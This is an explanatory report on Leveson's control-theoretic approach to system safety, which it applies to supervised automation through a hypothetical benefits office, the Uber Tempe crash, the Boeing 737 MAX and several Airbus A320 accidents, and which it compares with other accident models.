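# System safety theory and human supervision of automated decision systems

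## What does it mean to treat safety as a control problem?

System safety is a branch of engineering that deals with accidents in systems too complex to make safe one part at a time. American aerospace engineers founded it in the 1950s while building missiles and military aircraft. Nancy Leveson, of MIT's aeronautics department, later rebuilt it on control theory, the study of how one thing keeps another within limits. In her account, an accident happens when nothing in a system enforces the limits that keep it safe.

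Her theory covers people and organisations as well as machines. Researchers have therefore applied it to systems in which software makes or proposes decisions about a vehicle, a patient or a household's income, and a person approves, monitors or can stop those decisions. In this report, the person is the supervisor and the software is the automated controller.

### When every part works

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes an accident at a chemical plant in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser that removed the heat. The programmers' only instruction about faults was that the computer should leave every control where it was and sound an alarm if anything went wrong in the plant. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it sounded the alarm and froze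 the controls. By coincidence, it had just added catalyst to the reactor and had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere through the relief valve.

No component failed, although one could say that the instruction to the programmers did. Leveson agrees that the fault lay in the design of the whole system. Testing the computer against its specification would not have found that fault, and a more reliable computer would still have frozen the valves.

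*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) distinguishes reliability, the probability that a thing meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, from safety, the absence of accidents. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but the "safety of the valve" is meaningless unless one knows which plant it is in. Either property can exist without the other. For example, operators who ignore a procedure are unreliable, but some have prevented accidents by doing so.

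The 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands involved human supervisors as well as automated controls. According to Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), an automatic device shut a gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed, but this trapped the gas that was building up in the reactor. The control software, configured for normal operation, gave the operators little help during a restart and did not show them how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat.

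Software that sorts people can go wrong in the same way. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) cite an American example in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients and used the cost of their past care as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers were explicitly worried about bias. Such a model could predict costs perfectly and still direct care to the wrong people.

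### Losses, hazards and constraints

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as an outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death, a polluted river, or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. For example, a release of radioactive material from a power station is a hazard. Whether it kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the location of the nearest city. Engineers control neither, so they work on hazards, which they can control.

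Each hazard implies a safety constraint, a limit on behaviour that must hold for the system to stay out of the hazardous state. In the English reactor, water had to be flowing whenever catalyst went in, so the software always had to open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Treating safety as a control problem means finding these constraints and asking who or what enforces each one. Leveson calls the resulting accident model STAMP, in which component failure is one of several causes of accidents.

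### The loop and its four conditions

Enforcement requires a control loop. In a simple example, a thermostat is the controller and the room is the controlled process. The thermostat acts on the room by switching a heater on and off, and it receives temperature readings as feedback.

Leveson takes from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby four conditions that any controller must meet. A thermostat, for example, needs a goal (the set temperature), the power to act (the switch), the power to observe (the thermometer) and a model of the process (the current temperature, the target and the rule that heating warms the room). Control fails if any one of these conditions is not met. If the thermometer is mounted above a radiator, the rest of the room stays cold even though nothing is wrong with the goal, the switch or the rule.

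In a hypothetical benefits office, software compares claims with payroll records each night and scores every household on how likely the office is to be overpaying it. If the score is high enough, the software recommends stopping the payment. A caseworker can approve the recommendation, override it, or suspend the software for the whole office if it seems to be at fault. The controlled process is the household's benefit payments.

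A benefits office wants to avoid paying people who aren't entitled to the money, but the more serious loss is a family going hungry or losing its home. The hazard is that an entitled household doesn't receive its payment, which may lead to that loss if the family has no savings to get through the month. The constraint is that the office must not stop an entitled household's payment, and if it does, it must notice and restore the money before the rent is due.

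| Condition | Software | Caseworker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Flag likely overpayments | Pay entitled households, and only those |
| Power to act | Recommend a stop | Approve, override, suspend the tool |
| Power to observe | Payroll records | The screen, the case file, a call to the household |
| Model | Rules that link recorded income to entitlement | A picture of the household, and another of the software |

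Suppose a cleaner is paid every four weeks. That makes thirteen paydays a year, so one month has two. The software adds up income by calendar month, as its specification requires, finds double the usual pay and recommends stopping payments to the family. The payroll record is accurate, and the caseworker has been told to approve whenever the record supports the recommendation. The family loses its money even though the software and the caseworker both did what was specified, as the components did when the English reactor lost its contents.

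### A person above the machine

In this office's loop, records about the household go up to the software, which uses them to produce a recommendation. The caseworker sees the recommendation on screen. If the caseworker approves it, the approval goes down to the payment system, which stops the money. The caseworker can also bypass the software by telephoning the household or ordering a payment by hand. Leveson's diagram of a supervised loop shows these two routes as dotted lines because a supervisor may not have them. Without them, the supervisor learns about the process only through the machine being supervised.

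The last row of the table gives the caseworker two models, and Leveson insists that a supervisor needs both. The supervisor needs a model of the process to know what should happen, and a model of the automation to know what the software will do and why. A caseworker who hasn't heard that the cleaner's hours were cut has the wrong model of the household. Even one who knows the family well will have the wrong model of the software if they don't know that it counts paydays by calendar month, and may assume the doubled income comes from a new job.

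Pilots have died from the second kind of mistake. In 1995, an airline crew near Cali, Colombia, wanted to select a radio beacon called Rozo and typed "R", the letter on their chart. The flight computer used "R" for a different beacon, near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned toward mountains, where it crashed.

Leveson argues that a decision aid can lead to an accident even when a person makes the final decision, because the aid controls the process indirectly and must contain a model of that process, which may have errors. She therefore rejects the argument, which vendors and agencies may make, that a tool which only recommends cannot do harm. Her book shows how little a person may check while formally keeping the final decision. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s that overdosed several patients, at first required operators to enter the treatment settings twice, once beside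 the patient and once at the console. After operators complained about the duplication, the manufacturer had the console display the first set of values, which operators could confirm by pressing the return key. Operators were soon pressing it the required number of times in quick succession, without checking the values carefully.

### Three ways to supervise

The caseworker's job could take three forms, and they differ in what happens when the caseworker does nothing.

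If the caseworker must approve each decision, a recommendation that nobody reviews has no effect and the household keeps its payment. If the software stops payments by itself and the caseworker monitors it with the power to intervene, an inattentive caseworker will let every mistake through. The software might also decide alone and refer only the claims it cannot settle to the caseworker. The caseworker would then never see the cleaner's claim, because the software's rules settle it without any doubt.

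In her book, Leveson divides the possible human roles a little differently, into monitor, backup and partner. She leaves open which is best but is sceptical of the first two. People with little to do lose vigilance, and a monitor whose only information comes from the computer has no independent way to tell when the computer is wrong. A backup who is rarely in control loses both practice and an up-to-date picture of the process, and so is poorly prepared to take over. Having a person approve every decision avoids some of these problems, but only if the decisions come slowly enough for the person to keep up. Leveson asks that a computer under human supervision make its decisions "in a manner and at a rate that operators can follow".

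### Four ways an action becomes unsafe

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. Context decides, because the same action can be right for one household and ruinous for the next. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types:

1. The controller does not give an action that safety requires. The tool is misreading every household with four-weekly wages, and the caseworker does not suspend it.
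2. The controller gives an action that creates the hazard. The caseworker approves a stop for a household that is still entitled.
3. The controller gives a suitable action too early, too late or in the wrong order. The caseworker overrides a mistaken stop after the rent has fallen due.
4. The controller ends an action too soon or keeps it up too long. The caseworker suspends the tool, then switches it back on before anyone has corrected the income rule.

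The last type applies only to actions that have a duration, such as suspending the tool, and not to a single approval. Suspension is a control action like any other, and it can also create hazards if it lasts too long. If the tool stays off for weeks and the office must check every claim by hand, new applicants may wait unpaid.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but that claim covers only the categories. An analyst can still miss contexts in which an approval does harm, and STPA, Leveson and Thomas's search method, exists for that reason.

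### The levels above the supervisor

The caseworker is also part of someone else's controlled process. A team manager sets caseloads and instructions, and the head of the agency sets budgets and policy. Regulators, courts, insurers and unions are above the agency, and the legislature, which writes the law on benefits, is above them. Each level imposes constraints on the one below and gets feedback from it through reports, audits, complaints and hearings. Leveson adds a second, linked hierarchy for the people who develop the system. For example, the office needs to know that the contractor who built the scoring tool assumed monthly wages, and the contractor needs to hear about the cleaner's case.

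Every level must meet Ashby's conditions. A manager whose weekly report counts only closed cases has a goal and the power to act, but cannot observe wrongful stops. A line on the diagram shows that one level can send instructions to another, not that the instructions will be followed. Analysts then examine what happens when the instructions are wrong or the people below ignore them.

A level can also have feedback and not use it. In March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator on board was looking at a phone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) notes that Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour after each trip but rarely did. It presents the company's poor safety culture as the official cause. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives a fuller and more exact account, in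 which US investigators gave the operator's role as the probable cause and listed the company's ineffective oversight among the contributing factors.

### From process plants to public offices

Leveson based her 2004 model on spacecraft, airliners and chemical plants, and her 2011 book extended it to hospitals, water supply and the regulation of medicines. In a workshop paper written in 2020, Raji and Dobbe studied AI accidents without using Leveson's model. They compared real incidents with three problems from a 2016 taxonomy of AI safety by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and concluded that investigators seldom traced the harm to a technical malfunction alone. Two years later, Dobbe applied Leveson's theory to AI, taking seven lessons from her book and writing a counterpart to each for AI systems.

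| Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's counterpart for AI |
| --- | --- |
| Reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system, including the organisation that uses the model |
| Chains of events cannot describe accidents adequately | Set constraints on people and institutions as well as on code |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | Spell out the four conditions for control |
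| Operator error is a product of the operator's environment | Align the mental models of designers, operators and affected people |
| Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Extend hazard analysis to the software and its suppliers |
| Systems migrate toward higher risk | Keep audits, investigations and reporting channels running |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Build a culture in which people can report problems |

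Dobbe applies the four conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk classification system. The system informed decisions about families, so it had the power to act. It used illegitimate inputs, did not model what an accusation would do to a household, and had no safeguards among its goals. The illegitimate inputs fit Ashby's condition only loosely, because the condition is about whether a controller can ascertain the state of the process, and an input such as ethnicity would be illegitimate even if it predicted accurately. The gap in the model is more telling. Dobbe argues that if the model had included the effects of a false accusation on a family's money and health, the designers could have written constraints to rule such accusations out.

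*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) extend the theory to the danger that people lose control of AI systems altogether.

The theory fits public offices less well than industrial plants in one respect. Almost everyone agrees that a reactor should not explode, but a finance ministry and a claimant may disagree about whether a wrongful payment is worse than a wrongful refusal. The method starts from the losses that stakeholders name, and the *STPA Handbook* allows those stakeholders to be management, regulators or customers. Dobbe accepts that choosing the losses is an exercise of power, and wants the people affected by the decisions to take part in that choice.

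## How do accident models explain failures of supervised automation?

An accident model is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, and it affects what an organisation repairs afterwards. Investigators who assume accidents come from human error will collect evidence about what people did, and will probably recommend training or dismissal. Investigators who assume accidents come from weak control will also ask who should have noticed the error, and with what information.

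The 2018 death in Tempe is a useful case for comparing STAMP with several competing accident models, because an automated controller, a supervisor and a company each had a chance to prevent it.

### The crash in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It does not assign blame, and US law bars litigants from using its accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash largely from data that the car recorded.

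On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software was following a test route at about 45 mph. The only person inside was an operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road ahead, where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle, outside the car's path |
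| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 | Predicted that the bicycle would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Classified her as unknown, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, registered an emergency and began a one-second pause |
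| 0.2 | Ended the pause, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The software never classified the woman walking steadily across the road as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its type and past movements, but it discarded the past movements whenever the type changed. Each time it reclassified her, it therefore treated her as a new object with no history. Even if it had classified her as a pedestrian, it could not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because she was not at a crosswalk.

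Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so it designed the software to pause for one second when only hard braking could prevent a collision. The pause was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when it began. If, after the pause, braking within the software's limits still could not prevent the collision, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

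The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

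The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start a response that prevented the crash.

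Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors usually checked the footage only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

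### Event chains

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, compared an accident to a row of five falling dominoes: a person's background, a personal fault, an unsafe act or physical hazard, the accident, and the injury. Removing the third domino keeps the last two standing. Heinrich thought the great majority of industrial accidents came from unsafe acts, so he wanted employers to concentrate on those.

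Later methods still treated an accident as a sequence of events but no longer traced it to a person's character. One of them, Sequential Timed Event Plotting, gives each participant a row on a timeline and joins the events with arrows. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied it and seven other methods to the Tempe crash, using the NTSB's preliminary report and news coverage. Their timeline starts when the car leaves the garage and ends with the operator's emergency call. It includes the television show and the disabled braking system, but the method has no way to represent management or regulation.

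In Heinrich's terms, the unsafe act was the operator watching the phone, and the remedy is to stop operators from doing it. The NTSB's finding is similar, although it lists Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

Prosecutors also focused on the operator. In 2019 they decided they had no basis for charging Uber, which had settled with the victim's family. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* calls her a "liability sponge" for design failures.

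Leveson objects that investigators choose the events in a chain subjectively. The Tempe chain could begin when the operator put her phone in the console, when Uber removed the second operator, or when engineers decided that the software should pause. Each starting point suggests a different repair, and a repair to one link may achieve little. If Uber had removed only the one-second pause, the software would still have calculated that it could not avoid the woman within its braking limits. It would have sounded its alert and begun slowing gently one second earlier, at about the moment the operator looked up anyway.

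Crash investigators still have to establish what happened and in what order. Leveson's own method of accident analysis, CAST, includes a chain of the events closest to the loss, so her objection is to investigators who stop at that chain.

### Swiss cheese

The British psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese with holes in them. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. Some holes are active failures, unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the process. Others are latent conditions, weaknesses that designers and managers build into a system and that may do no harm for years.

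The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System turns this picture into a checklist with four levels. Stanton and colleagues filled it in for Tempe as follows:

- **Unsafe acts:** the operator watched her phone, and the pedestrian did not use a crosswalk.
- **Preconditions:** the operator had conflicting tasks, the factory braking was off, and the software misclassified the woman.
- **Supervision:** Uber gave one operator too much to do and did not plan for risky behaviour by operators.
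- **Organisation:** Uber failed to identify risky behaviour in its test programme.

The remedy is to close the holes or add slices. The NTSB reasoned similarly when it described the factory braking and the second operator as layers of safety redundancy that Uber had removed. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had restored both and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the operator looked away from the road for several seconds.

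Leveson criticises the most common accident models for assuming that accidents come from component failures. Kroll and colleagues make the related complaint that the Swiss cheese model treats failure as random.

Neither criticism is quite fair to Reason. His latent conditions include bad designs and poor management decisions, which need not involve a broken part and are not random. An example is Uber's decision to put only one operator in the car, with hardly anyone checking the footage.

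A narrower criticism of the Swiss cheese model is harder to answer. The model shows barriers as separate slices, but in Tempe they depended on one another. Uber's engineers accepted a pause in braking partly because they counted on the operator to take over. The car's factory braking was off because it interfered with Uber's own system, so adding one barrier had removed another. An investigator who treats barriers as separate may recommend a new one without asking how it will affect the others.

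The checklist also covers only causes within the organisation. Arizona's decision to let Uber test without submitting a safety plan does not fit any of the original four levels, although some later versions add a level for government.

### Functional resonance

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, starts with why work goes well. Conditions never quite match the plan, so people constantly adjust what they do, and these adjustments are why most work succeeds. Occasionally several ordinary adjustments coincide and reinforce one another, as small pushes on a swing add up when their timing is right. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance. In his view, the same kinds of adjustments produce both success and failure, so an investigator who looks only for errors will miss their shared source.

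In Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), the analyst first lists the functions that the work requires, such as watching the road or classifying an object. The analyst then describes how each function varies on an ordinary day and how its output affects the others. Finally, the analyst looks for combinations of these variations that could grow out of control, and for ways to monitor or dampen them.

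Stanton and colleagues used FRAM to identify 13 functions in the Tempe crash and found that seven did not behave as safe operation required. Used this way, FRAM produces something close to a list of failures, which Hollnagel wanted to move away from.

An analysis closer to his intentions would begin with the trips on which nothing happened. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times with the software driving. She had to look away from the road now and then because she had taken over the second operator's task of noting unusual events on a tablet. The pause in braking prevented sudden stops for false alarms. Reclassifying an object did no harm if the object stayed out of the car's lane. All three conditions were tolerable on most trips. On the night of the crash, the operator looked down, the classification kept changing and the pause began,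 all within six seconds.

The remedy is to stop such variations from coinciding. For example, the software could slow the car whenever it keeps reclassifying an object ahead, or alert the operator at that point instead of waiting until a collision is almost certain.

Leveson's criticism about component failure does not apply to FRAM, because resonance needs no broken component. But everyday adjustment explains only part of what happened in Tempe. It accounts for an operator who glances at a tablet, and perhaps for one who has learned that glancing away is usually harmless. It does not account for watching a television show, which did nothing to get the work done and which Uber's rules prohibited. An explanation also needs to cover why nobody enforced the rule. FRAM is not much help with that at the higher levels because, as Stanton and colleagues note, it does not cover governments and regulators.

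### STAMP

An investigator who uses STAMP first identifies the hazard and then looks for the constraints that nobody enforced. In Tempe, the hazard was a car on a collision course with a person. The NTSB did not use STAMP, but its findings include most of what such an analysis needs.

| Controller | Safety constraint | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving software | Stay clear of people wherever they cross, and brake hard if a collision is imminent | Discarded the woman's past movements, paused, then planned only a gentle slowdown |
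| Operator | Watch the road and take over in time | Watched her phone |
| Uber's engineers | Do not switch off a protection without fully replacing it | Switched off the factory braking, which could do things that their own system could not |
| Uber's managers | Make sure that someone is watching the road | Removed the second operator and rarely checked the footage |
| State of Arizona | Allow tests only if the developer has a plan for inattentive operators | Did not ask for an application or a plan |
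| Federal road safety agency | Check that developers test safely | Left safety reports voluntary and did not require its approval of them |

CAST is the procedure for doing this kind of analysis after a loss. Analysts use it to find out why the control structure failed to prevent the loss and how to change that structure, not to decide who was at fault. They set out the events, identify the hazard and the constraints, and draw the control structure as it was at the time. They then work upwards from the physical process, asking at each level why the controller's decisions seemed reasonable to the people who made them, given what they knew.

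Asking this question about the Tempe crash shows, as a timeline would not, that one part of Uber was training operators for jaywalkers while another had left jaywalking out of the software's process model. The training course used motorised dummies to simulate jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. A CAST analyst would ask what feedback the engineers received from the operators, and why it had not led anyone to correct the software.

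Stanton and colleagues concluded from their own CAST analysis that the failures at every level mainly involved control rather than feedback. The NTSB's final report, which they did not have, makes this hard to accept. The operator got no alert until 0.2 seconds before the impact. Managers had video of their operators but seldom watched it. Arizona had no procedure for learning how Uber planned to keep operators attentive. Several controllers lacked feedback or did not use it, and could hardly have corrected a problem they had not noticed.

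STAMP also gives a reason not to name a single root cause. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, and so would the car's factory braking system, if Volvo's simulation is right. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 recognised the woman as a pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. If any one of several changes would have been enough, an investigator's choice of root cause depends more on what they want to fix than on how the crash happened.

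The violations also made one another worse. The operator's inattention was more dangerous because the engineers relied on her to intervene in an emergency, and it could continue because the managers were not checking on her. If Uber had dismissed her and changed nothing else, the next operator would have faced the same long, uneventful drives with the same lack of oversight.

The analysis is still not objective, because someone has to decide which constraints should have existed and how far up the control structure to go. Stanton and colleagues included a brick path on the central reservation that looked like a crossing and may have drawn the woman to that spot. The NTSB described the path, which the city later replaced with rocks, but did not list it among the causes. Leveson's complaint about event chains, that the investigator's choices shape the result, also applies to her own method.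 CAST's advantage is that the analyst has to draw the control structure, so other people can see what is missing and argue about it. Researchers have tested whether two analysts would draw the same one.

### Can anyone prevent such accidents?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better analysis would be enough. He developed his theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. The theory rests on two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly affects others, which leaves little time to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. Extra safety devices make the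 system more complex, so they may make matters worse. He concluded that people should not build such a system if an accident of this kind would be catastrophic.

The Tempe crash fits this theory in part. The coupling was tight, since the software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. The clash between the two braking systems is also the kind of trouble Perrow expected extra safety devices to cause. But a pedestrian crossing a city street at night is foreseeable. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a statement attached to the report. Perrow distinguished normal accidents from those in which failures follow a foreseeable path, and he might well have put Tempe in the second group.

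Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two properties and much of his case against redundancy. They cite the 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium added for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. They reject his conclusion because redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers, and they rank it among the least effective. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, loosen the coupling between its parts, or add interlocks that block dangerous combinations. They don't need to predict every cause of an accident, just as shipbuilders provide lifeboats without listing every way a ship could sink.

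Uber's later changes give this argument some support. When it resumed testing, it kept to a one-mile loop and a top speed of 25 mph, which gave the software and the operators more time to react. It also changed its radar frequencies and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority. Both braking systems could then run together, so the conflict that had led Uber to switch one off had an engineering solution. But that solution restored redundancy and added rules for managing it, and Perrow would have regarded those rules as another possible source of failure.

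The disagreement is partly about what organisations are willing to give up. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that people choose complex, tightly coupled designs because these often do more and work more efficiently, and that engineers alone cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. Uber told investigators that having one operator per car let it put more test cars on the road, and it adopted the slower speed and the second operator only after someone had died. Leveson and her co-authors are probably right that engineers could have prevented the Tempe crash with existing methods. Perrow's pessimism is more convincing as a prediction about whether a company in a hurry will let engineers use those methods.

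## Why do supervisors misread the automation they watch?

The operator in Tempe was not looking at the road, but other supervisors have watched their automation closely and still misunderstood what it was doing. Their process model, the picture of the process that a controller acts on, no longer matched the process.

Leveson classifies control flaws by where they occur in the control loop. A controller can receive wrong instructions from above, follow an unsuitable procedure or act on a false process model. Equipment can fail to carry out a correct command. Two controllers can also conflict, as in 2002, when two aircraft collided over southern Germany because one crew obeyed its collision-avoidance device while the other obeyed air traffic control. She argues that accidents most often come from false process models, especially when every component works.

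A process model can be wrong from the start, and the feedback that should correct it may be missing, false or late. The controller may also draw the wrong conclusion from accurate feedback. Skill and attention cannot make up for missing feedback. Leveson cites a basic principle of systems theory that no control system performs better than its measuring channel, the path by which feedback reaches the controller.

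### How a process model goes wrong

Pilots of the Airbus A320 often program their approach as soon as air traffic control assigns a runway. If the runway changes and they enter the new one, the computer deletes the altitude and speed limits they had entered, including those that still apply. Leveson cites a simulator study by Nadine Sarter and David Woods in which experienced pilots did not know this, so their model of the automation was wrong before they took off.

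Missing feedback contributed to the 1995 crash near Cali. The crew selected the wrong beacon and were also searching for a waypoint (a named position on their route) that they had already passed. The cockpit display did not show waypoints behind the aircraft, so it did not indicate that they had passed this one.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, a misleading light in the control room led operators to believe that a relief valve in the reactor's cooling system had closed when it was stuck open. The light showed whether the valve had electric power, not whether it was open. When the power went off, the light went out, but the valve didn't close as it should have. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

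Feedback can also stop without anyone noticing. At another nuclear plant, engineers replaced an analogue alarm system with a digital one, and argued that they needed no safety analysis because the two did the same job. The old system's screens went blank when it failed, but when the new one failed, its screens froze, and the operators did not immediately realise they were looking at old information.

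In another of Leveson's cases, an air traffic controller misinterpreted accurate information. She had just taken over a shift when she called an aircraft and got no answer. Her predecessor had not mentioned the aircraft in the handover briefing, and when it left her airspace, the next controller did not call to ask about it. She took each of these as a sign that the crew had already switched to the next controller's frequency. The crew had not switched, and they were out of contact for an extended time.

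When feedback arrives late, a supervisor's mental model matches an earlier state of the system, not the current one. During the Three Mile Island accident, more than a hundred alarm lights were on, and the computer's printer ran hours behind events and at one point jammed.

### Mode confusion

A mode is one of several sets of behaviour a machine can follow, one at a time. Early cockpit automation had few modes, and pilots mostly selected them by hand. People tend to check the effects of their own actions, so pilots usually caught a wrong selection quickly. Newer systems have many more modes and can switch between them without a direct command. A pilot who did not make the switch has no reason to check its effects. Sarter and Woods found that in advanced cockpits the dominant error is failing to act when action is needed.

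One A320 crew entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. They had probably just pressed a button to change how the aircraft steered left and right, without realising that it also changed how the aircraft descended. The computer treated the entry as 3,300 feet per minute, a much steeper descent, and the aircraft crashed into a mountain.

Another A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990, for more complicated reasons. The pilot flying selected a lower altitude, probably unaware that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered earlier. Because the aircraft was that close, the automation responded by starting an "open descent", with the engines idling. He had also switched off his flight director, a display that shows a pilot how to steer, and assumed that his colleague had done the same. If both had been off, the automation would have used the engines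 to hold the aircraft's speed. But his colleague's was still on, and each pilot could see only the status of his own. The pilot flying discovered what had happened only ten seconds before impact, too late to recover from idle.

The pilot had a gap in his model of the automation, could not see his colleague's switch, and was busy. An investigator who described this only as a failure to monitor the mode display, which did show the change, would leave out these factors. His model also affected where he looked. Some A320 pilots report that they no longer scan their instruments in a fixed pattern and instead look where they expect something to change, so a pilot with a false model may not look at the instrument that would correct it.

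### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s did, and they were mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing did not describe the software in the pilots' manuals.

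On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read far too high. The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and the display showed that the captain's and first officer's speed and altitude readings differed. Nothing on the display indicated that MCAS was pushing the nose down. The alert for a disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work, because Boeing's software had tied it to an optional display. The pilots could see and feel the nose going down, but had to work out the reason while dealing with several other warnings.

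The captain could raise the nose again with a switch on his control column, but this also reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again a few seconds after he released the switch. He countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who did not counter it strongly enough. ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain involving Boeing 737* records that the aircraft hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died.

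Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction below "hazardous" or "catastrophic" on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), a higher rating would have led to a more rigorous analysis, which could have revealed the design's problems.

The three-second figure came from guidance by the US aviation regulator. The crew of flight 610 took about eight seconds, as did another Lion Air crew who had the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, concluded in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that Boeing's assumptions about the crew's response were incorrect once MCAS activated repeatedly, as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The designers,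 too, had a false process model, in their case of the pilots.

With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, the previous evening's crew cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and flew on safely to Jakarta. So pilots could control the fault without knowing about MCAS. But the crew did not report the shaking column or the switches they had used, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew learned how serious the problem had been.

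After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and reminded pilots how to cut power to the motor that moves the stabiliser. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same kind of malfunction and cut the power. They then could not turn the stabiliser by hand because the aircraft was flying too fast, and when they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. The crew had a better model of the automation than the Lion Air crew, but not enough time or control of the aircraft to use it.

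### From belief to action

The STPA method of hazard analysis originally did little to help analysts understand why people act as they do. *Engineering for humans*, France's 2017 thesis under Leveson, added a model of the human controller. Analysts use it to ask how the person chose an action, what the person believed about the system, and how those beliefs arose.

Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016) explain the procedure in *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, using a General Motors example of a car that parks itself while the driver supervises.

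| Step | Parking example |
| --- | --- |
| Identify an unsafe control action | The driver does not brake when the computer fails to react to an obstacle |
| List what the driver needs to know | Whether the system is on, whether it is reacting properly, and whether an obstacle is in the car's path |
| Find beliefs that could be false | The driver thinks the system is on when it is off, or expects it to brake by itself |
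| Explain how a false belief arose | The system switched itself off, and the driver did not notice or did not understand the change |
| Explain how the driver could choose wrongly even with true beliefs | The driver does not know that the brake pedal still works, tries to switch the system off instead, or is waiting for it to act |

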